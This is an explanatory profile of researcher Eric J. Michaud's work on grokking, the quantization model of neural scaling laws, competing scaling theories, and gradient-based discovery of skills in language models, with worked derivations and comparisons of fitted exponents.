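# Eric J. Michaud on neural scaling, discrete skills and the features inside language models

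## Michaud's path into the field and his work on grokking

Eric J. Michaud studies what neural networks learn internally and how that changes as they train and grow. His best-known work is the quantization model, a theory of why larger language models make steadily smaller prediction errors. He has also worked on the structures inside language models that represent concepts, and on grokking, in which a network becomes good at new examples long after it has memorized its training examples. Most of this is joint work, and other people led several of the papers.

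Michaud studied mathematics at Berkeley from 2017 to 2021. His homepage mentions collaborations from those years with radio astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence, with Erik Hoel on deep learning theory, and with Adam Gleave on AI safety. He was introduced to AI safety as a summer intern in 2020 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre. He then did a physics PhD at MIT under Max Tegmark, finishing in 2025 with a thesis titled "Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts". His CV also lists a residency that summer at the interpretability company Goodfire, where he studied sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's internal states into parts. By April 2026 he was at the Astera Institute, a non-profit in California, which he gives as his affiliation as a co-author of Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), *There Will Be a Scientific Theory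 of Deep Learning*.

### Basic terms

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An input passes through the network layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers each layer produces are called activations. The loss measures prediction error. For a language model, it measures how low a probability the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

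Training loss is the error on the examples used in these steps, and test loss is the error on examples held out of training. A network has overfitted if its training loss is low but its test loss is high, and it generalizes if both are low.

A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent. If loss fell as N^-0.1, where N is the number of parameters, then every tenfold increase in N would cut the loss by about 21%, whether the network grew from a million parameters to ten million or from a billion to ten billion.

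Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient in this process, but the result is hard to understand because it is complex. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by working out, from its weights and activations, which algorithm it runs.

### First papers

The internship with Gleave led to Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect reward. When nobody can write the reward down as a formula, a second network can learn to predict it. Michaud and his co-authors probed such networks with hand-made inputs and with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the predicted reward. In one small grid world, the correct reward was 1 when the agent covered a goal block. The learned function output roughly 1 whenever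 no goal block was visible, so deleting the block also earned the reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network mostly relied on the score display. These networks had trained on the true reward, which should be easier than learning from people. The researchers acknowledged that saliency maps cannot show whether a wrong reward function will produce wrong behaviour. When they added a second goal to the grid world, the learned reward gave very different numbers from the true one, but agents trained on it did almost as well.

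Two other papers are less closely related to Michaud's main research. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) fed random noise into a layer and measured how much information about the noise remained in the next layer. In small networks, this quantity changed most when the loss was falling fastest. In *Precision Machine Learning*, Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022) asked what changes when a network must fit data very exactly, as in the search for an exact scientific formula.

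### Parallelograms among embeddings

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers (the architecture behind language models) learning operations such as modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The networks fitted the training sums early but got the held-out sums right only much later, and rather abruptly.

Ziming Liu led the first of the two grokking papers, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), and Michaud is the fourth of its six authors. Most of the paper concerns ordinary addition in a simplified network. The network treats the numerals as arbitrary symbols. Each symbol i has an embedding E_i, a list of trainable numbers. The network adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that must output the answer.

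Suppose the training set contains 1 + 4 but not 2 + 3, and the embeddings of the symbols 1 to 4 have become evenly spaced on a line, say at 13, 16, 19 and 22. For 1 + 4, the decoder receives 13 + 22 = 35 and has been trained to output "five". For 2 + 3, it receives 16 + 19, which is also 35, so it again outputs "five", the correct answer. The general condition is E_1 + E_4 = E_2 + E_3, which in two or more dimensions means that the four points form a parallelogram.

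The embeddings fall into this pattern because the decoder must give the same output for two training sums that have the same answer. If we also assume, as an idealization, that the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, then the two embedding totals must be equal. So training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 forces E_2 − E_1 = E_1 − E_0, and training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 forces E_4 − E_3 = E_1 − E_0. Together these give E_4 − E_3 = E_2 − E_1, which rearranges to E_1 + E_4 = E_2 + E_3. This is the parallelogram for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, neither of which is among the four training sums used to derive it.

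With enough such equations, the line can only be shifted or stretched as a whole. In the paper's example with the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 possible sums are enough (the paper counts eight, but lists 2 + 4 twice). With too few, some embeddings can sit off the line, and the network can't work out some of the unseen answers. This is how the paper explains the critical training-set size. For the numbers 0 to 9, there are 55 sums, and the threshold is about 40% of them, or 22, both in theory and in the trained networks.

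The theory also predicts how long a network takes to generalize. It treats the embeddings as particles that drift until every parallelogram equation holds, and the slowest part of that drift determines the time. Below the threshold, the slowest rate is usually zero, in which case the network never generalizes. Above it, more data raises the rate and shortens the time. Trained networks followed the same trend, but the numbers did not match closely. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues suggest that this is because the theory leaves out the decoder. Real networks also formed fewer parallelograms than ideal ones would.

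None of this yet explains why memorization comes first. For that the group varied the learning rates (the size of the training steps) and the decoder's weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They sorted the runs into four phases by whether accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps:

- Comprehension: training and validation (held-out) accuracy both pass, less than 1,000 steps apart.
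- Grokking: both pass, with a longer gap.
- Memorization: only training accuracy passes.
- Confusion: neither does.

A fast, capable decoder tended to memorize the training data before the embeddings became organized, while a fast decoder under heavy weight decay ended up in the confusion phase. Grokking occurred in a band of settings between comprehension and memorization, and the paper concludes that it looks like a symptom of badly tuned settings. Results from a transformer learning addition modulo 53 were consistent with this. Its embeddings formed a visible circle just as it generalized, and heavy dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made it generalize in under 1,000 steps and removed the grokking. The circle's appearance is only correlated with generalization, however, and the paper acknowledges that structure could be present earlier in a form that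 its plots would not show.

### Large weights and delayed generalization

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), the second paper, moved from embeddings to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The researchers trained the network at many fixed norms, rescaling its weights to the chosen norm after every step, and recorded the final training and test loss for each.

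Training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm. It is high at very small norms, then falls and stays near zero. Test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm w_c. A network with a weight norm above w_c can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data.

Grokking follows if a network starts with a weight norm above the critical value w_c. The network quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set, and after that only weight decay changes its weights. With weight decay of strength γ, the norm shrinks from its starting value w_0 as w(t) ≈ w_0 e^(−γt), so it reaches w_c at t ≈ ln(w_0/w_c)/γ. The predicted delay is therefore inversely proportional to γ. A network that starts at twice the critical norm takes about 7 units of training time to reach w_c when γ = 0.1 and about 69 when γ = 0.01. For a transformer on addition modulo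 113, this relationship held over roughly two orders of magnitude. On handwritten digits it held only for γ between about 0.1 and 1, and with weaker decay the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts.

Standard initial weights are usually too small to produce grokking, so Michaud and his coauthors made them larger. They also used smaller training sets, because with plenty of data the training and test curves nearly coincide and grokking does not appear.

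| Data | Network | Training examples | Initial weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Three-layer perceptron, width 200 | 1,000 of 60,000 | 9 times standard in the weight-decay runs | Fits quickly, generalizes much later |
| IMDb (film reviews, positive or negative) | Two-layer LSTM, an older network for text | 1,000 | 6 times standard | Fits within 100 steps, starts to generalize around 1,000 |
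| QM9 (a property of small molecules) | Graph convolutional network | 200 | 3 times standard | Test loss drops sharply around 10,000 steps |

These effects are weaker than on arithmetic, and the set-ups are artificial. The molecule run is also awkward for the theory because it used no weight decay. The paper infers that some implicit regularization (a tendency of training to favour simpler solutions) must have occurred, but does not identify it.

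Arithmetic groks even with ordinary initial weights, which *Omnigrok* attributes to the way the embeddings change during training. In addition modulo p, a decoder working from random embeddings must memorize on the order of p² sums. Once the embeddings are orderly, it only has to distinguish about p totals and can do so with much smaller weights. A weight norm that suits the random embeddings is therefore too large for the orderly ones. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the norm rose during overfitting, then fell below its initial value as the network generalized. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark instead held the norm at 0.8 times its standard initial value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost vanished. This is the paper's strongest evidence because the experiment directly controls the norm in the setting where grokking first appeared.

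### Does the weight norm cause the delay?

An early objection came from *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), which called a spherical zone of good weights too strict a requirement. The most damaging evidence came in 2025, when Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues produced grokking with no weight decay while the weight norm was rising (*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*).

Their explanation starts with how a classifier computes its loss. The network gives each possible answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Once the network gets every training example right, multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that after overfitting, the gradient points largely in this direction, which for many networks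 amounts to scaling up the weights. As the scores grow, the wrong answers become too small to affect the total, because in 32-bit numbers adding anything smaller than 2^-23 (about one ten-millionth) to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss then becomes exactly zero, the gradient from the correct answer vanishes, and learning stops.

To test the first half of this, they replaced the softmax with a function that grows linearly, which prevented the numerical failure. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113 had been stuck at chance. With the new function they grokked without weight decay, while their norms increased substantially. To test the second half, they removed from each update the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights. A transformer trained this way reached 100% test accuracy on modular subtraction within 400 steps, without overfitting first.

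So a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. *Omnigrok* is also wrong, at least for this loss, to describe an unregularized network as no longer changing after it overfits. Prieto and colleagues found that the network keeps scaling itself up until the floating-point arithmetic fails. The problem is less acute in the main digit experiments in *Omnigrok*, which used squared error, because that loss penalizes overshooting. Much of the paper's practical advice still holds, however, because weight decay pulls the weights back along exactly the direction in which the useless updates push them. This also explains why weight decay induces grokking so reliably.

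Prieto and colleagues also review two rival accounts. Varma and colleagues propose that weight decay favours a generalizing solution because that solution uses weights more efficiently than memorization does. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network first fits the data "lazily", barely changing its internal features, and only later learns useful ones. Neither account needs a critical norm, though both are compatible with large initial weights delaying generalization.

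Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to settle the matter by controlling the norm directly. In freely trained networks on modular addition, the norm at the moment of grokking was almost constant for a given task and weight decay, varying by 1–2% across different amounts of training data. But this value did not act as a threshold. When they clamped the norm at a chosen multiple of it for the whole of training, the networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at. Only the time to grok changed, growing exponentially with the held norm. By their fit, raising the held norm by a tenth of that value roughly doubles the time.

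This is consistent with the constrained run in *Omnigrok*, where a small fixed norm nearly eliminated the delay. But if a large norm delays generalization without preventing it, the right-hand arm of the U-shaped curve may partly reflect how long the training runs lasted.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Layer normalization, a standard transformer component that rescales activations, alters the effect because the size of the weights no longer sets the size of the outputs. The delay carried over only partly to sparse parity, a different kind of task. They also cite Golechha, who found grokking without weight decay and with a growing norm on MNIST and IMDb, two of the datasets in *Omnigrok*. The supporting papers are not independent, because they come from the same group. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay from the shrinking norm. *Spectral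 Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) locates the immediate precursor of generalization in the network's representations rather than its norm. The best current reading is that the norm strongly controls the timing of grokking in small networks without normalization and is one of several influences elsewhere.

### Which circles survive

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper with Michaud as third author, examines which representations a network ends up learning for modular addition. Networks solve this task by placing the numbers around circles, on which neighbours can differ by 1, 2, 7 or some other amount. Each arrangement corresponds to a frequency. Random initial embeddings contain a faint trace of every frequency, but only three to five circles remain after training.

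Which frequencies survive training depends largely on their initial strength. Across ten random embeddings with 50 training runs each, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When the group changed a chosen frequency's strength before training, it survived nearly every time if set well above the average and rarely if set well below. Early growth also mattered, and a simple classifier given both measures predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy.

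The circles compete, but the network needs more than one. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one from a trained network, it could not do the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Larger embeddings kept more circles, so some of the circles in a bigger network are redundant. The ecological analogy in the title is loose in places, because the equations for competing species overfitted the data and a simpler linear system described the circles better. In some runs, frequencies that had started at almost nothing recovered in preference to the two that seemed most likely to survive, and the paper does not explain why.

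## The quantization model: why average loss falls smoothly

When a network groks modular addition, it is learning a single task, and its test accuracy rises rather abruptly. A language model has an enormous number of things to learn, and its average loss falls smoothly, following a power law as the number of parameters, the amount of data or the number of training steps increases. Researchers call this pattern a neural scaling law. Single abilities can still appear suddenly, with a model of one size failing at a task and a somewhat larger one succeeding, although researchers dispute how often this is more than an artefact of how the task is scored.

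Michaud led *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), written with Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark. The paper proposes that the two observations fit together because a network learns a great many separate skills, each in a small jump, and the smooth curve is an average over the jumps.

### The assumptions

The unit of the theory is the quantum, a piece of knowledge or a skill that a network either learns fully or does not learn. Recalling a particular fact might be one quantum, and continuing a numbered sequence another. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete packets. The theory makes three assumptions about quanta:

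- Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scaling up takes the network further down the list.
- The use frequency of a quantum, meaning the share of tokens on which it helps prediction, follows a power law. For the k-th most used quantum, p_k is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

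With α = 0.5, for example, the hundredth quantum helps on a thousandth as many tokens as the first.

Parts of the quantization model appeared in earlier work. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter analysed a learner that picks up discrete features with power-law frequencies, each the first time it appears in the data. The expected error falls as a power law, but the actual error varies a lot from one training set to another. Michaud and colleagues reduced this variation by requiring many examples to learn each quantum. They also extended the argument to the number of parameters and compared it with real networks. Another influence was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had reverse-engineered a grokking network. In 2022 he suggested that sudden transitions might be everywhere in training, and that a smooth loss curve could be the sum of many of them.

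### Deriving the power law

Suppose that every token depends on at most one quantum. The paper calls such tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. Suppose also that a network's average loss on the tokens that use quantum k is b before it learns the quantum and a afterwards. Learning quantum k then lowers the overall loss by (b − a)p_k. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on every token that needs a later one, so its overall loss is

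L(n) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum of k^−(α+1) over all k greater than n is close to the area under the curve x^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α. This gives

L(n) ≈ L_∞ + C n^−α

Here L_∞ = a is the loss that remains however many quanta the network learns, and C collects the constants. The difference L(n) − L_∞ is the reducible loss. This derivation assumes that every quantum brings the same gain. If rarer quanta instead start from a higher loss, equal to −log p_k, the result is still a power law, but with a logarithmic correction.

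If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters has room for a number of quanta proportional to N, and its reducible loss falls as N^−α.

For data scaling, the assumption is that a network can learn a quantum only if at least τ training examples use it. About D·p_k of D examples use quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn, n, is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Because p_n falls as n^−(α+1), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used.

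With α = 0.5 again, halving the reducible loss requires four times as many quanta, because 4^−0.5 = 1/2, and therefore four times as many parameters. The rarest of these quanta is 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer than the rarest one learned before, so the network needs eight times as much data for that quantum to appear often enough to be learned. If the network is short of both parameters and data, it needs both increases, which take about 32 times the compute, since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

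### A task with known quanta

Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity to check whether networks can behave this way. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Only one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 small problems. Every problem has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the three are on and 0 otherwise. For example, if a problem uses bits 4, 31 and 77 and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The i-th problem appears with probability proportional to i^−1.4, so α = 0.4.

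The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps on fresh batches of 20,000 examples. To vary the amount of data, the researchers trained a wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded the lowest test loss for each.

The average loss fell roughly as a power law in all three cases, but the loss on each single problem stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally sooner for common problems than for rare ones. The network solved a given problem only once its size or the amount of data passed a rough threshold. The experiment shows that ordinary training can learn discrete skills roughly in order of frequency, and that the average loss then looks smooth. It is not evidence that text contains such skills, because the data were designed to contain them with power-law frequencies.

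The predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. One reason is that the time to learn a problem grew as p_k^−0.81 instead of p_k^−1, so the network learned rare problems faster than expected. Correcting for this in the same derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35. The derivation also assumes an endless supply of rarer quanta, but there were only 500, which steepens the curve towards its end.

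When the group varied α, the measured parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was well above the prediction for small α. The group suspects early stopping caused this second discrepancy, because the number of problems learned did follow the predicted D^(1/(α+1)) when they also counted problems learned after test loss reached its minimum.

### Exponents in language models

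If the theory holds for language, the parameter exponent should fix the data exponent. The best-known measurements come from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^x + B/D^y

to a large set of training runs. E is the irreducible loss, and x and y are the exponents for parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and obtained a different fit. More recently, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, fitted the same formula to three architectures trained on the same text: a transformer, a recurrent network, and a hybrid with one transformer layer in every four.

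| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted by the quantization model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Merrill and colleagues, transformer | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Merrill and colleagues, hybrid | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Merrill and colleagues, recurrent | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The original Chinchilla exponents were encouraging for the theory, but the corrected ones are not. The newer transformer fit agrees with the theory, though the uncertainty on these exponents is wide. In the theory, α is a property of the text, so all three architectures should share it. The measurements are too imprecise to rule out a shared α or to confirm the predicted gap between the two exponents.

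Exponents from different studies are also hard to compare. For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 and far below Chinchilla's. Much of the gap with Chinchilla probably arises because Kaplan's formula leaves out the irreducible loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this omission can easily lower an exponent by more than a factor of two. Even within Pythia, the quantization model's prediction fit poorly. It predicted an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but the measured exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06.

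Merrill and colleagues used the theory to investigate why the hybrid needs less data than a transformer. They extended the quantization model by assuming that an architecture cannot compute some skills compactly and must approximate them with something like a lookup table, which takes more parameters and more examples. Under this assumption, a more capable architecture should have better coefficients but the same exponents. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the hybrid's data coefficient B was 83.7 against 94.9 for the transformer, a statistically clear difference. However, fixing the two exponents at the same value conflicts with the original theory, and a version of the hybrid that should in theory be less capable scaled about as well as the full version. The team cautions against reading much into the model's exact exponents.

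### Why rare skills might not take so long

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offered a possible correction to the step exponent. Ziming Liu led this paper too, and Michaud is the third of its five authors. The team trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task should have taken about ten times as long to learn, but it took roughly twice as long. Progress on it sped up just as the network finished learning the common one, which the paper calls the Domino effect.

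Their explanation is based on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a skill that appears a tenth as often changes the weights a tenth as much. Adam, the optimizer in most of these experiments, rescales the changes. The effect is clearer in SignGD, a simpler relative that moves every weight by the same fixed amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned it, its gradient fades, and the next skill determines the directions at the full step size.

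In the idealized version, a network learns skills one at a time in strict order, and each takes the same time. Learning n skills then takes time proportional to n, rather than n^(α+1) as in the original model. The reducible loss falls as S^−α, where S is the number of steps, so the step and parameter exponents are equal. This prediction is much closer than the original one to the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.35 and 0.37. On multitask sparse parity, both exponents changed with Adam's settings. For the settings that trained best, they tended to lie between the two predictions, α/(1+α) and α.

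This would explain how a network can learn rare skills quickly, but not how it can learn them from few examples. If a skill must appear τ times in the data, the network needs an amount of data proportional to n^(α+1) to learn n skills, whatever the optimizer does. The Domino effect therefore helps only when optimization is what limits learning. In a long enough run, the data requirement would become the tighter limit and bring back the lower exponent.

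Liu and colleagues also simulated a richer model in which each skill is a random direction in parameter space. When there are more skills than dimensions, the directions overlap and the skills interfere. If the kth most common skill is used with frequency proportional to 1/k, the original theory gives a parameter exponent of zero. The simulation gave about 0.34, which closely matches Chinchilla, but it used only 1,000 skills and is weak evidence of how often real text uses each skill.

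### How parameters and data combine

The Chinchilla formula adds one term for parameters to another for data, so going from 100 million to 400 million training tokens should lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

In the quantization model, parameters and data both limit the number of quanta a network learns. Extra data can reveal more quanta, but a small network with no room left to learn them gains little. A large network can still learn them, so the benefit of extra data should grow with model size.

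Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with five model sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and four training sets of 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They trained each of the 20 combinations for many passes over its data, tuning the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay to get the lowest loss they could. The benefit of extra data did grow with model size.

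They then compared formulas. Drawing on Michaud's essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (January 2026), they wrote the quanta law as

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of unique tokens. The theory gives the limits of this formula, in which either parameters or data are unlimited. The way it joins them is a convenient choice. Their own extension, SoftQ, adds a constant ρ that controls how sharply the network passes from being short of parameters to being short of data:

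L = E + (A N^−ρ + B U^−ρ/(1+α))^(α/ρ)

When ρ = 1, this is the quanta law. The comparison also included a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) designed for repeated data. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of each formula; the losses themselves are roughly 3. For the held-out column, the researchers fitted the formulas to the three smaller training sets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. The last column uses a separate set of runs by Kim and colleagues.

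| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations | Held-out 400M tokens | Runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.0265 | 0.0311 | 0.0404 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.0233 | 0.0325 | 0.0330 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0150 | 0.0238 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0079 |

The quanta law has the fewest constants and about half the error of the Chinchilla formula. This is good evidence for a shared limit but weaker evidence for discrete skills, because Kaplan and colleagues had already used a coupled formula in 2020 without a theory of skills, and SoftQ reduces to a case of that formula when E = 0 and ρ = 1 + α.

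The fitted constants are also unstable. In the quanta law, α was 0.135 on the 20 combinations and 0.496 on the runs by Kim and colleagues, although both sets draw on the same web corpus, DCLM. If α were a property of the text, the two values should be close.

The setting is also small and differs from most large training runs, which use trillions of tokens and repeat few of them. The additive formula can still do well in those runs. Merrill and colleagues fitted it to models of up to about a billion parameters, and it predicted the loss of two 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3% and that of a 32-billion-parameter model to within 1.7%. Xu and colleagues have shown that the formula fails when unique data is scarce and compute is plentiful.

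### Other routes to a power law

Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. An older theory, from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan's *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), describes such a process. It treats the data as lying on a d-dimensional surface, which a network with N parameters can divide into about N patches, fitting a simple function on each one. The width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the function on each patch is linear, its error shrinks as the square of the width, and the squared error as the fourth power, which gives a loss proportional to N^(−4/d). A parameter exponent of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions. In this theory, a larger network makes a more accurate approximation everywhere on the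 surface but learns no new skills.

Michaud had worked on this approach before the quantization model. *Precision Machine Learning* pointed out that when the target function is built from simple operations, d can be the largest number of inputs to any one operation instead of the dimension of the whole problem.

The two theories may describe different kinds of data. Ari Brill argued this in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), using percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. When links are sparse enough, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster behaves like a quantum. With more links, one giant cluster dominates, and the neural network has to approximate a function across it, as Sharma and Kaplan supposed. Brill tested the theory on artificial data, so whether language fits the first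 case, the second or a mix of both is still unknown.

Barkeshli and colleagues challenge the assumption that frequencies must follow a power law. They built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, generated sequences by stepping from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. Neither the node frequencies nor the step probabilities followed a power law, but the loss did, with average exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the loss much better than an exponential curve.

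Ordinary statistics explains some of this. A program that only counts how often each step occurs has an excess loss that falls roughly as 1/D, because its probability estimates get steadily more precise. The result does not refute the quantization model for language, where the frequencies of words and many other things do follow power laws. But it removes an easy argument for the model, because the loss can follow a power law even when the data do not.

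Cagnetta and colleagues (February 2026) predict how loss falls with training data from two measurable properties of text. Correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. More training data lets a model detect weaker correlations and so use a longer context. If correlations fall with distance t as t^−β, the usable context grows as D^(1/(2β)), because the noise in estimates from D tokens shrinks as D^(−1/2). If the remaining uncertainty about the next token also falls with context length m as m^−γ, the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). This formula has no free constants, and it closely matched the data exponents of small transformers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. The quantization model has no comparable prediction for language, because nobody can yet list the quanta in a text and count how often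 each one helps.

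## Do language models learn skills one at a time?

Michaud and colleagues knew the quanta in multitask sparse parity because they had built them into the task. To look for quanta in ordinary text, they recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million held-out tokens. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens. These tokens add little to the average loss, most of which comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. If each token depended on a single quantum, losses should cluster around two values, as they do on sparse parity, but the losses in Pythia did not.

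### Sharp and gradual curves

On some tokens, the loss fell steeply between one model size and the next, but more typically it improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, a token with a single sharp drop is monogenic, and one whose loss falls gradually is polygenic, meaning that several quanta help to predict it and models acquire them at different sizes. For instance, predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists might draw on grammar, conversational habits and some physics, each of which would lower the loss a little.

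But enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. In his January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud worries that the polygenic reading adds "epicycles" to the theory, like the extra circles early astronomers added to planetary orbits to fit their observations. The 2023 paper had already acknowledged that the two labels presuppose the theory, so sorting tokens into them can't support it.

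With 10 million tokens to search through, some of the sharp drops will be due to luck. A model's loss on a given token depends partly on its random seed, which determines things like its initial weights, and the 2023 analysis used only one training run per size. Michaud and his coauthors raised this possibility and suggested training several models of each size. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, made the same point about noise. Michaud followed it up by comparing Pythia-160m models trained from different seeds. This is the right comparison because scale cannot explain a difference between two models of the same size. The original curves had no such control, so they are weak evidence that any particular token is monogenic.

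### Finding skills from gradients

The 2023 paper also tried to list some of the quanta. Its method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, groups tokens that a model seems to predict in the same way:

1. Choose tokens that the smallest model, Pythia-70m, predicts correctly with a loss below 0.1 nats, which corresponds to a probability above 90%.
2. Drop those that copying could explain, where the token completes a three-token sequence that appeared earlier in the document. These are very common, and the method had trouble grouping them.
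3. For each of 10,000 remaining tokens, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights inside the model's layers. This gives a list of about 19 million numbers per token.
4. Compare every pair of gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
5. Convert these values into similarity scores and apply spectral clustering, an algorithm that splits the tokens into groups with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups.

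The reason for step 3 is that if the same part of the network produces two predictions, both gradients should be concentrated on that part's weights.

With 400 clusters, many were coherent. One contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. Another contained line breaks in text with lines of roughly fixed length, which a model can predict only by tracking the current line's length. Most clusters involved a single output token, but there was usually a shared reason for predicting it. The researchers also tried the method on a model trained on simple children's stories. The clusters there included "time" after "Once upon a", commas after an opening phrase such as "One day", and nouns that the story had mentioned earlier.

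If cluster sizes reflect use frequencies, the k-th largest cluster should have a size proportional to k^−(α+1). Pythia's exponent, α = 0.083, therefore predicts a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was about −1.24, which is compatible with the prediction because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But this is a very loose test, since an error of 0.2 is more than twice the predicted α, the quantity that matters for scaling. On multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, their method gave about −1.1.

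The method also assigns each token to exactly one cluster, as if one mechanism produced each prediction, but most of the Pythia curves suggest several. It can therefore find candidate skills but can't show that skills are discrete. It examines only tokens with almost no loss, which contribute least to the average loss that the theory is meant to explain. In a December 2023 talk, Michaud said that not all the clusters were meaningful and that it was "kind of complicated" whether the theory describes language modelling.

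### Are sudden abilities real?

Benchmarks seemed to offer more direct evidence of discrete learning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness usually comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

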